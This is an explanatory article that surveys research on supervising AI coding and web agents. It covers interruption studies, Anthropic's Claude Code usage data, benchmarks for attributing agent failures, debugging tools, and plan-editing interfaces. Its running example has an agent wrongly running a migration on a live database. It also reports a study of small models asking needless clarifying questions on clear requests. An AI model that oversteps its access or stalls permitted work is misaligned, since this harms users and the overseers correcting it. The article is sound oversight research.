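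In one failed run, the user wanted to compare walking and driving times to a university, and the agent had already entered a starting point on the map. The user then wrote that the trip should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. The agent acknowledged the message but left the old address in the "From" field, so it reported times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, the agent changed the field and had the map calculate both routes again. It had to update the website as well as its own plan, because the old address was still in the field.

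Agents that recovered usually did so within about ten actions of the message. Later messages didn't hurt Opus, the strongest model, which succeeded on 47% of tasks when the message came 20% of the way through the run and on 57% when it came at 80%. Sonnet fell from 47% to 42%. This fits the earlier SWE-Bench Pro results, in which late answers kept much of their value, since an agent can refill a web form about as easily as it can rewrite a function. Agents had more trouble with several changes in a row. When Zou and colleagues split the missing information into three messages of different types, Opus finished 42% of the tasks and DeepSeek 21%.

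A user may also interrupt with a separate job, such as "fix the checkout page first", and expect the agent to return to the refund feature afterwards. InterruptBench doesn't cover this, but *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) does for agents that navigate physical spaces. These agents have to complete the inserted task and then resume the original one from wherever they end up.

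Instead of redirecting an agent, a person can stop it and start again. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed preferred this, because an agent that had gone wrong often stayed wrong even after they gave it the right context. A restart removes the misleading text from the model's input, but it also repeats useful work and doesn't undo what the agent has already done elsewhere. Restarting the refund run after step 3 means redoing only two file reads and a function, while restarting after step 7 leaves the new column in the live database.

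### How closely people watch

Those interviews took place in July and August 2025. The 17 developers rarely monitored a run in real time, and most never deliberately read the agent's reasoning. They preferred to divide the work into small tasks, let the agent finish each one quickly and judge the result. When they suspected trouble during a run, it was usually because of an indirect sign, such as an unusually long running time or too many turns in the conversation. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer, and all 17 delegated fairly small tasks, so the findings may not apply to an agent that works for an hour.

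A year later, 57% of the 203 developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. A developer who glances at the screen now and then could truthfully give that answer, so it contradicts the earlier finding less than it seems to. Their most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked (51%). About a third had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command. Most interruptions therefore seem to protect the quality of the work, which is a different purpose from that of approval gates.

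People also differ in what they do after stepping in. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people doing 20 web tasks each with an agent they could pause or override at any time. On the ten tasks everyone did, an average run took 8.7 steps, and the person carried out 1.6 of them. People stepped in to correct errors or break loops, to deal with awkward page elements such as drop-down menus, and to state preferences they hadn't thought to mention. For example, someone buying toothpaste might not name a brand until the agent picked the wrong one.

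The researchers sorted the participants into four groups. Hands-off users hardly ever intervened. Takeover users also intervened rarely, but tended to finish the task themselves when they did. Hands-on users stepped in often and alternated with the agent, while collaborative users made short corrections earlier in the run and handed control back. The clustering method returns as many groups as researchers request, so the number four means little. Whether users hand back control is a more useful distinction, because an agent that stops for good after every takeover would suit the takeover users and annoy the collaborative ones.

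### Anthropic's records of Claude Code

The largest body of evidence on interruptions comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It covers millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's API, which other businesses use to build agents on its models. Claude classified the records because privacy rules prevented staff from reading them. In Claude Code, the unit is a *turn*, which starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

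People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent, since those who no longer check each action beforehand have more reason to interrupt.

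That is a reasonable reading, but there are others. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction, as the company acknowledges. Longer turns would also raise the rate, because each one gives the user more time to interrupt. If experienced users' turns lasted almost twice as long as beginners', their 9% per turn and the beginners' 5% would amount to about the same number of interruptions per minute. The comparison also includes only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may always have worked differently from other users.

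Claude also sorted 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason for the stop:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
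| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The help so far was enough to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | To take the next step personally, such as testing | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The list isn't exhaustive, and the human reasons add up to only 68%, but it gives some context for InterruptBench. People actually change their minds in about one interruption in 20, and they supply missing context or corrections in about a third. Many of the other interruptions don't require the agent to adapt, because the person has what they need or wants to do the next part. A high interruption rate therefore doesn't directly measure how often the agent fails.

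Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. At every level of complexity, it asked more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic says that the questions may not have been good ones or may have come at the wrong moments.

Anthropic's employees intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes the drop in interventions encouraging, since interventions would also fall if people stopped paying attention. But the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, and Claude judged which sessions succeeded. The models, the product and the employees' skill also changed during those months, so the figures don't establish that intervening less often improved the work, and it is more likely that better agents needed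 less correction.

Anthropic examined 998,481 individual tool calls made through its API. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Overall, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% seemed to have a person involved, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, seemed irreversible. The figures for human involvement are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none.

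The time available to intervene in a run varies greatly. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, barely long enough to read what the agent was doing. The 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened slightly.

### Evidence from outside the company

Records like these can show how often people interrupt and how that varies with experience, but not whether the interruptions were wise, because nobody knows how the same runs would have ended without them. The records also come from a company that sells the agent, and almost all of them cover programming, where people can test the result.

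The best independent check is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of almost 18,000 sessions, up to September 2026, from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for beginners, but Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3%. The two datasets cover different people, months and definitions, which may explain the disagreement. Still, the result makes Anthropic's claim that the agent stops itself more often than people stop it look less general.

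Baumann and colleagues also found that users objected without interrupting in another 45.7% of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. These objections were about ten times as common as interruptions. Even people who are willing to push back mostly wait until the agent has stopped. Waiting suits short turns better than long ones, and by then the longest turns lasted almost an hour.

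Anthropic's figures on automatic approval are also out of date. When the company collected them, users had to choose to turn off the prompts. About a month after the study appeared, the company announced auto mode in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. This mode is now the default, so new users start with few prompts, and a future rise in automatic approval would be much weaker evidence of growing trust.

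### When is the right moment?

Suppose a watcher thinks there is a probability *p* that the run has gone off course. Interrupting a good run costs *I*, and leaving a bad one alone costs *W*. Interrupting is worthwhile if

*p* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *I*, which is the same as *p* > *I* / (*I* + *W*).

If a needless interruption wastes two minutes and a missed error causes 18 minutes of extra work, the developer should step in once the chance of an error exceeds 10%. Just before the migration on the live database, a missed error might cause several hours of extra work, so even a slight doubt is enough reason to interrupt. Two people who agree on what they see can therefore step in at different moments because they value their time and the possible damage differently.

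People seem to disagree a great deal about when to intervene. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, gave three people the same written instructions and had them mark where they would have intervened in a 56-action run by a coding agent. They marked eight, six and 15 actions, and no action was marked by all three.

Raw agreement hides this, because most actions need no intervention. The two most similar annotators marked eight and six actions, three of them the same, and both left 45 unmarked. They agreed on 48 of 56 actions, or 86%. But two people marking eight and six actions at random would agree 78% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they reached:

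κ = (0.857 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781) = 0.35.

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Another pair scored −0.18, and a similar measure for all three people came to 0.05. One annotator had at first marked 53 of the 56 actions and had to start again with clearer instructions. One run and three people are too few to show how much supervisors disagree in general. The agent also fixed the bug in the end, so the outcome doesn't show who was right.

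It's hard to build an alarm for the right moment to interrupt if people can't agree on when that is. Modgil tried a program that converts an agent's actions into human-like emotions, including "frustration" on a scale from 0 to 1, with an alarm that called for a pause whenever frustration reached 0.7. In all five runs tested, which had 28 to 59 actions, the alarm went off between actions 12 and 21 and stayed on until the end. The first version of the paper claimed this happened because the agents never recovered from difficulty.

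A correction in the second version withdraws that explanation. Frustration was meant to fade over time, but the fading never ran and none of the program's eight rules could lower it, so it could only rise, whatever the agent did. The result therefore shows a flaw to avoid when designing alarms. The total number of errors in a run has the same flaw, but the number of errors in the last five actions can fall when the agent recovers.

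A language model can also monitor a run. On the 56-action run, GPT-5.4 mini never recommended intervening, even when given the agent's full history. GPT-5.4 rarely did so when it saw only the last few steps, but with the full history it flagged between 14% and 32% of actions, depending on the type of intervention.

Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, found the opposite tendency in a different setting. They had people and language models teach a simulated student, a small language model working through brain teasers. The teacher saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could send one message at any point. Fifty people took part, 25 of them in this condition.

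People acting as teachers intervened in 74% of cases, on average 74% of the way through the student's reasoning. The four models in the same role intervened in 94% of cases, on average only 24% of the way through, and were more likely to give away the solution. When the teachers saw the complete reasoning first, and the models also learned whether the final answer was right, the models intervened less often and later, while people behaved much as before.

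The title suggests that the models were wrong to help so much, which is a fair criticism of a teacher. But the student would have failed 24 of the 30 puzzles, so a helper who stepped in only when needed would have done so 80% of the time. On the six puzzles that the student would have solved, models interrupted in 72% of cases and people in 37%. But if all the puzzles came up equally often, people must have missed about one failure in six, and the models almost none.

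Someone supervising an agent has more reason to interrupt early than someone helping a student, who can learn from struggling. A coding agent that struggles mainly uses up time and money. It may also act on a bad idea and do damage before the supervisor has seen three quarters of its reasoning, a risk that doesn't arise with riddles. The human timing of 0.74 is therefore not a target for supervisors. The finding about information probably does carry over. A monitoring model that receives only the beginning of each run may constantly interrupt good work, so its designers should test it on successful runs as well as failed ones.

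Guo and colleagues avoided the question of the ideal moment by training models to predict when a particular kind of user would step in. Accuracy rose by 61–63% relative to the untrained models, and users rated agents with such a predictor 36.8% more useful. Their score for timing is odd, though. It is

σ(*c* − 0.2 × Σ*d*²) / σ(1),

where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), *c* is 1 if the model predicts the exact step and 0 otherwise, and each *d* is the number of steps by which a false alarm came too early. A perfect prediction scores 1. A model that never predicts an intervention still scores 0.68, while one that finds the right step after a false alarm three steps earlier scores only 0.42. For a supervisor who wants to protect a live database, that ranking is backwards.

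Simple triggers may be more dependable than a general judgement that something is wrong. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% when instructions were ambiguous. People who had interrupted agents for using too much time or money were much more likely than others to want a check-in when the agent used more of either than expected (63% against 20%). A harness doesn't need to assess the quality of the work to detect an overrun, an edit outside the agreed folder or the same command repeated five times.

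None of these triggers would have caught the wrong assumption about refunds. To interrupt the agent in time, the developer would have had to read the function at step 3 and notice that it could only refund the whole charge.

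## Correcting a wrong step, and learning from the correction

Suppose the developer lets the refund run finish, then tries to refund half an order and can't. Restarting would discard steps 1 and 2, in which the agent correctly found the payment code. The developer can instead go back to step 3, tell the agent that the shop gives partial refunds, and let it continue from there.

Finding the wrong step is usually harder than fixing it. An ordinary program tends to stop with an error message where it fails, but an agent can make a mistake and carry on without one. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that the effects of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later.

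### The decisive error step

Most research on this problem follows a definition by Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if the trajectory τ ends in failure and 0 if it ends in success. Take a step *t* at which an agent made a mistake, replace the action *a*ₜ with a correct one, keep the history before it, and let the later actions change to fit. If τ′ is the new trajectory, the mistake is a *decisive error* when

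*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ′) = 0.

A run can contain several decisive errors, and the *decisive error step* is the earliest of them.

Say the shop's owner asks an agent how much the shop paid out in refunds last year. At step 2 the agent opens the refund records and reads the amounts as dollars, although the shop stores them in cents. It then removes duplicates, sorts the refunds by month, adds them up and draws a chart. Nothing looks odd until step 12, when the agent reports refunds of $1.9 million for a shop that sold only $400,000 of goods.

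Step 2 is the decisive error step because it is the earlier of the two decisive steps. Replacing it with the correct reading changes the answer to $19,000. Step 12 is also decisive, because an agent that noticed the impossible total could have gone back and checked the units. The owner might first suspect step 7, where the agent added up the months, but that step isn't decisive because a more careful sum would still be in the wrong unit.

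That makes this step the best explanation of the failure, but not necessarily the easiest place to fix it. Here the owner could tell the agent to divide the final figures by 100 and redraw the chart. But if the agent had opened the wrong table at step 2, it would have to redo every later step.

Researchers differ on what should happen after the replacement. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness", while Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, rerun the system from the corrected step and keep any new mistakes it makes. The difference matters when a run contains two unrelated mistakes. Suppose the refund run succeeds only if the feature is right and the live database is untouched. If the developer corrects only the assumption at step 3, the agent may still run the migration on the live database at step 7. If the developer corrects only step 7, the feature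 still can't refund half an order. Under re-execution, neither correction alone makes the run succeed, so the run has no decisive error. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, step 3 is the decisive error, because everything the agent does afterwards is assumed to be correct.

The result of a rerun also depends partly on luck. If an agent would succeed 30% of the time from a given step without a correction, one successful rerun is weak evidence that the correction worked. Three successes in three reruns would happen only 2.7% of the time without the correction.

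A third version takes the division of labour into account. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and an agent assigned to catch such errors misses it two steps later, they attribute the failure to the checking agent. This helps a developer decide which agent to improve, but it means the same mistake can be decisive in one team and not in another.

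### How well people agree

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, the first benchmark for this task, from 184 failures in 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts on AI agents spent about 84 hours, or roughly 27 minutes per failure, labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step. Each was unsure about 15–30% of their own labels. They discussed those until everyone agreed, so the benchmark gives one answer even for failures that were hard to judge.

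Part of the difficulty came from the logs, which show what each agent wrote but not what it had received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from such a log. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with complete inputs and software for rerunning them. Its annotators, working independently, reached a Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa, of 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step. Modgil's annotators, who had to decide when to interrupt a run, agreed barely more often than chance. People probably find it much easier to agree on where a run went wrong after seeing how it ended.

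*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions whether a failure has a single cause. For its benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts each judged every step in 289 logs, giving a reason for each fault and the action the agent should have taken. They disagreed about which step was faulty in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst who expects the agents to start with a web search blames a different step from one who accepts starting with code. Both strategies can work, so both answers are defensible. MP-Bench keeps all the experts' judgments and ranks the steps by how many experts marked each one.

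The two benchmarks conflict less than they seem to, because Chen and colleagues have a rule for assigning responsibility when one agent should have caught another's error, while In and colleagues deliberately gave their annotators no guidance. A shared rule can remove some disagreement, but it doesn't prove that the chosen step is the real cause. Someone who only wants to rescue the current run doesn't have to choose among several defensible causes, since any correction that works will do. The ambiguity matters more when a company uses the labels to decide which agent to retrain, or to score software that finds errors automatically.

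### How well models find the step

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested several methods for finding the agent and the step responsible for a failure. The best method for finding the agent was right in 53.5% of failures, and the best for finding the step was right in 14.2%. Recent models do much better. The table shows how often different methods find the exact step in the two parts of Who&When. One part contains algorithm-generated runs, which average 9 steps, and the other contains runs from a hand-crafted team of agents, which average 29.

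| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess (Jin and colleagues) | 16.4% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading one step at a time (Jin and colleagues) | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| ReCast, a classifier that uses a model's internal activations (Jin and colleagues) | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Zheng and colleagues) | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (Zheng and colleagues) | 52.4% | 35.7% |

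The last two rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The percentages are based on only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so a single long run changes a percentage by 3.6 points. Opus 5 named the right agent more often than the right step, in 67% of short runs and 82% of long ones. A person who relied on one of these models would look at the right agent most of the time, but at the wrong step in about half of the short runs and nearly two thirds of the long ones.

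A near miss can still save reading time. *DeFA* (2026) reports that models reading one step at a time found the exact wrong step in 22–27% of Who&When failures and came within three steps of it in about 60%. The 60% figure is less useful than it sounds, because in a nine-step run, always guessing the middle step comes within three steps of seven of the nine possible answers.

Better records help an agent find the faulty step more than reruns do. On TraceElephant, an agent that could search the complete record found the faulty step in 30% of failures, compared with 17% without the inputs and the description of the system. Letting it also rerun the system raised the figure to 33%. The reruns probably add so little because they can only test steps that the agent already suspects.

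Some published scores are far higher. Who&When Pro has 12,000 failed runs, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). It creates each failure by planting an error in a run, so it needs no experts to find the faulty step. ReCast finds 91% of the planted errors in its test set. But Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, show that planting an error can leave traces that reveal its location. In the two agent systems that record their reasoning, a simple word-based classifier found 95–100% of the errors by reading each step in isolation. In one of these systems, the recorded reasoning stops at the planted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers filled in reasoning after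 the error.

Natural mistakes are harder to spot this way. On AFTraj, a benchmark with both planted and natural mistakes, a word-based classifier found 66% of the planted ones and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. Xu and Gao didn't test ReCast, but its 33–45% on Who&When, where the agents made their own mistakes, is a better guide to what a developer can expect. Even there, a method may get some answers right by guessing from a step's position. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore scores methods by how much they improve on such a guess.

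In and colleagues blame the low scores partly on benchmarks that accept only one answer. When they sampled a model several times, its answers covered many of the causes that different experts had named. Their criticism of the older scores is reasonable, but a test with several right answers is also easier to pass by luck, and a person still has to read the resulting list of possible causes.

Zheng and colleagues suggest another reason. They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), to identify the faulty step. For Qwen 7B, the probe identified it in 48% of short runs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14%. They conclude that models contain information about the error that their answers don't reflect. They may be right, but the probes were trained on labelled runs and the models answered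 without that training, so a probe could also have learned what a labelled error typically looks like.

### Editing a message and running on

A person who suspects a step is wrong can test this by changing the step and seeing what happens. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney et al., 2025) describes AGDebugger, a free tool from Microsoft that supports this for teams of agents. The tool saves the state of every agent before each message. The user can pause the team, scroll back, rewrite an earlier message and restart from there. AGDebugger then restores the agents to roughly their state at that moment, for example by reopening the web page one of them was reading, and shows the new branch beside the old one.

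The researchers tested it with 14 people on two failed runs by a team of five agents. One task asked how many times the New York Yankees player with the most walks in 1977 batted that season. The team took 71 messages to reach a wrong answer on that task, and the other run took 90.

Six participants had 15 minutes to look for the errors in each run. They spent about ten of those minutes reading before they tried any changes. They described the errors equally well with the full tool and with a version that couldn't edit or restart, but five of the six preferred the full tool.

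The other eight participants received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer one run to the right answer. Of their 24 edits, 14 made an instruction more specific, such as telling the web agent to sort the table by walks and read the first row. Five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan. Only two participants got the right answer, and both had edited messages near the beginning. Later edits often had little visible effect, perhaps because the model's context still contained a long history of earlier messages.

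Two successes are too few to establish that early edits work better, and no comparison group restarted the runs without edits. But the agents consistently failed these tasks on their own, so luck probably doesn't explain both successes. The result also shows that knowing the error isn't enough to correct it. Several participants told the web agent to visit three sites in a single instruction, a reasonable request that failed because that agent handles only one action per instruction.

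*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) presents a similar tool for coding agents, which pauses the run at breakpoints and shows how the code changed at each stage. In a study with twelve people, those using the tool found 60% of the bugs, compared with 17% for those reading ordinary logs. The bugs were in the software around the model, so a developer can fix them permanently. The tool made almost no difference to how well people answered questions about what the agent had done during a run (67% correct, compared with 64%).

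Both tools require a person's time for every failure. *DoVer* (2025) instead has a model propose a cause, make a small edit and rerun the system. This rescued 18–28% of failed runs on general assistant tasks. A harder limit is that a tool can restore the agents to an earlier state but not the outside world, such as the shop's live database.

### From one correction to fewer interventions

Most corrections fix one run and leave the agent unchanged. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) write in the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that multi-agent systems largely lack ways to turn a diagnosis into a lasting change. A developer can easily supply a missing fact, such as a refund policy, by adding it to the agent's standing instructions, but a bad habit is harder to remove.

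*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studies agents' habit of asking a question when the request is already clear. It proposes that each intervention by a supervisor marks a moment when something inside the model went wrong, so researchers can look for the cause at that point. The test agent receives a one-line request, such as to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and a list of three items. It must either act on one item or ask a question. Each request appears twice with the same wording, once with a list that contains one match and once with a list that makes the request ambiguous.

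Four of the paper's five models asked needless questions on 82–93% of clear requests, a range the introduction gives for its models in general. The fifth, Phi-4, did so on about 36%. All five are fairly small, and the researchers chose them from thirteen model families because these models sometimes asked and sometimes acted on clear requests. In HiL-Bench and Ambig-SWE, larger agents mostly guessed when they should have asked.

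Despite the title, the supervisor's interventions came from a fixed rule, not a person. The rule has access to the right item and flags each needless question. To check the rule, an independent annotator judged 60 cases and agreed with it almost completely (a kappa of 0.90).

The researchers recorded each model's activations just before it replied, and trained a linear probe to separate cases where it asked a needless question from cases where it acted. In new cases, they shifted the activations along the direction defined by the probe's weights and let the model continue. This is similar to the test for a decisive error, but it replaces part of the model's computation instead of an action. The shift turned 72–100% of the needless questions into direct actions, depending on the model. Random directions changed at most one case in 74, but they were tested with a gentler shift, at which the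 probe's direction changed only 12–20% of cases in four of the models.

A second probe detected whether the request was ambiguous. In the four models that asked most often, the internal state already differed between clear and ambiguous requests, even when the model went on to ask. Changing this signal had almost no effect on the reply in the two models where the researchers tried it. Training these models to recognise ambiguity would therefore target an ability they already have.

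Software can use the two probes together, shifting the model's internal state only when one probe indicates that the request is clear and the other indicates that the model is about to ask a question. In three rounds of 200 requests with Qwen2.5-3B, this correction reduced errors from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. Instructing the model not to ask unnecessary questions led to more interventions in every round. With the correction, however, the model acted on two to four more ambiguous requests per round without asking. The study gives such an action the same weight as a needless question, but a user would surely rather answer a question than have the agent send the wrong draft.

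To make the change permanent, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the supervisor's corrections in two ways. Narrow fine-tuning changed only the layers around the point where the shift had worked, and ordinary fine-tuning changed all layers. On Qwen, the narrow method met all the criteria in all three rounds, while the ordinary method made the model ask too few necessary questions. On most other models the result was reversed. After narrow fine-tuning, gemma-2-2b stopped asking questions altogether, even on a group of 100 test requests that were all ambiguous. Outside Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning met the criteria in nine of ten rounds. The researchers wrote down two rules for predicting which method would work better, but both failed on new models. Ordinary fine-tuning is therefore the better default, as long as somebody checks that the agent still asks when it should.

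Some habits can be corrected without training. In 45–67% of cases, three models asked a question again after receiving the answer. The harness had left the agent's earlier question out of the text it received, so the agent had no record of having asked. Once the harness included the question, the repetition stopped completely in the two models the researchers rechecked.

Records of real interventions would be much messier than the output of a fixed rule. Some people in Anthropic's data interrupted Claude Code only because they already had what they needed. If a company treated those interruptions as signs of error, it would train the agent to avoid behaviour that was fine. Zavattari and colleagues leave tests on real records to future work.

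### Learning from experts who can only rule answers out

These corrections all require somebody who knows what the agent should have done, and there may be no such person for work that spans several specialities. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness isn't heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such partial answers.

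Their method applies to questions with *K* possible answers and one specialist for each. For every question, the software picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer belongs to that person's field. A yes gives the correct answer. A no rules out one option, and each wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out. Let *q* be the share of these "no" questions on which the AI system avoided the excluded option. The estimated accuracy is

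*A* = (*K* − 1) × *q* − (*K* − 2).

Suppose specialists have ruled out one of four options on each of 200 questions. The AI system avoided the excluded option on 180 of them, so *q* is 0.9 and its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. A system that is wrong on 30% of questions will choose the excluded option in a third of those cases, because there are three wrong options. That is 10% of all questions, which matches the 20 answers the specialists caught.

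Ruling out one option gives less information than naming the right one, so the estimate is less precise. To match the precision of *n* fully labelled questions, the method needs

(1 + (*K* − 2) / *A*) × *n*

questions with an excluded option. In the example, that is about 3.9 times as many. With 200 exclusions the estimate has a standard error of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for 200 full labels. The random choice of specialist also produces a yes about a quarter of the time, which would add some 67 full labels here. Weighting the two sources by their precision reduces the standard error to about 4.2 points.

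The formula also magnifies specialists' mistakes. If they sometimes rule out the right answer and this lowers *q* by one percentage point, the estimated accuracy falls by three points with four options and by nine points with ten options.

Yin and colleagues also used the estimate to improve agents. Some software searches for better agent designs by trying many variations and keeping those that score well. When the researchers replaced the usual accuracy score with their estimate, the search still found designs that performed better. The specialists' answers therefore changed how the whole agent worked, although none of the specialists could have corrected a run.

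The same approach might reduce the time people spend testing software that looks for the agent responsible for a failure. A payments specialist could say "the fault isn't in the payment agent" without spending 27 minutes on the whole log. Yin and colleagues didn't try this, and their formula assumes that every question has exactly one right answer. If In and colleagues are right that many failures have several defensible causes, two specialists could each truthfully say that their own agent was at fault in the same run.

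## Shaping the plan and the division of work among agents

When an orchestrator splits the refund feature among several agents, the developer can change the plan as well as correct an individual agent's work. The developer can add, remove, reorder or reassign subtasks, or change which results each agent receives from the others. These edits take the least effort before any agent has started work, but the developer also has the least evidence then that something is wrong.

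### A plan as a graph

Suppose the orchestrator proposes this plan:

| Subtask | Needs the result of | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the refund rules | – | 2 minutes |
| 2. Add refunds to the test database | 1 | 5 minutes |
| 3. Connect to the payment service | 1 | 10 minutes |
| 4. Build the refund screen | 2 and 3 | 15 minutes |
| 5. Test the whole feature | 4 | 8 minutes |

As a directed acyclic graph, this plan has five nodes and five arrows: 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 3→4 and 4→5. No arrow connects subtasks 2 and 3, so two agents can do them at the same time.

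Subtask 1 contains a mistaken rule that every refund covers the whole order. If the developer changes the rule to allow refunds for any part of an order, the other four subtasks change too. The database has to store an amount instead of a yes or no, the payment agent has to send that amount, the screen needs a field for it, and the tests have to include a refund of half an order.

Before the run, this edit costs nothing but the developer's time. Later, agents may have to redo finished work. If *c*(*u*) is the cost of subtask *u*, correcting subtask *v* costs up to

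*c*(*v*) + Σ *c*(*u*), summed over the finished subtasks *u* that depend on *v*.

A developer who notices the wrong rule right after subtask 1 loses 2 minutes of work. The loss rises to 17 minutes after subtasks 2 and 3, 32 after subtask 4, and all 40 after subtask 5. These figures are upper limits on lost work, because an agent can often adapt what it has already done. They exclude damage outside the plan, such as a change to the live database.

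The arrows also show which subtasks the developer doesn't need to redo. A mistake in subtask 2 affects subtasks 4 and 5 but not subtask 3, the payment connection, so correcting it at the end takes 28 minutes. A plain numbered list would not show that subtask 3 is independent, and rerunning everything from subtask 2 onwards would take 38 minutes.

Changing an arrow changes what information an agent receives. In this plan, the testing agent receives only the finished screen. An extra arrow from 1 to 5 would also give it the rules, so it could catch a screen that breaks them, but not a rule that was wrong from the start.

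### AMBIPOM and its three axes

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, presented in May 2026, describes a prototype called AMBIPOM for editing plans of this kind. The paper classifies edits by *mode*, *scope* and *level*. The mode is semantic if the person writes feedback and a language model revises the plan, and structural if the person changes the graph directly. The scope is global if the feedback concerns the whole plan, and targeted if it concerns selected nodes. The level is low for a single change to a node or arrow, and high for an operation that combines several changes, such as merging or splitting subtasks.

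The developer would make a global semantic edit by typing "add a fraud check" for the whole refund plan, and a targeted one by selecting subtask 4 and typing "make separate screens for customers and staff". Drawing the arrow from subtask 1 to subtask 5 would be a low-level structural edit. For a high-level one, the developer could click on subtask 4 and have the model split it without further instructions.

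The screen has a chat panel beside the graph. Each node shows its subtask, agent, inputs, outputs and status. After a node runs, it also shows a log of what the agent did, such as the code it wrote or the searches it made. The user can run one node or the whole plan, and the chat records the changes.

With targeted feedback, the planner, GPT-4o, receives only the selected nodes and a list of the inputs and outputs that connect them to the rest of the plan. It writes a replacement for those nodes, and the software inserts it without changing the rest. The software can't insert a replacement that lacks an output another subtask needs.

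### How people edited their plans

Thirteen people from an industry research lab each used AMBIPOM for four questions and a simpler version, with only global feedback and low-level edits, for four others. The questions, such as finding the distance between two basketball players' birthplaces, needed several agents. Participants started from a supplied plan that could contain errors.

People reached a correct answer on 71% of questions with the simpler version and 64% with the full one, although the researchers had expected the extra tools to produce better plans. With 52 attempts on each version, the difference is four answers, which is weak evidence that the tools did harm. The study also had no condition in which agents ran the supplied plans unedited, so it doesn't show how much the editing helped.

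People rated structural editing as less mentally demanding with the full version (3.9 versus 4.4 on a seven-point scale), but they made more edits, an average of 45 per task instead of 30. Nobody named manual editing as their favourite method overall, and seven of the 13 preferred automatic splitting and merging for changes to the plan's structure. They still used manual edits for small repairs, often after written feedback had changed something larger.

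One participant compared replanning the whole graph to "rolling a dice" and worried that it would ruin the parts that were already right. People mostly wrote feedback as orders, such as "split this node". Only nine of their 178 messages described a problem and left the solution to the model. Ten people inspected and cleaned up the plan before running it. The other three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to edit.

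Towards the end of the sessions, which lasted 70 minutes to almost three hours, people checked intermediate results less and accepted answers that looked plausible. This is the same problem as approval fatigue, and a graph with many editable nodes gives a tired person more to check.

### How the planner handled the feedback

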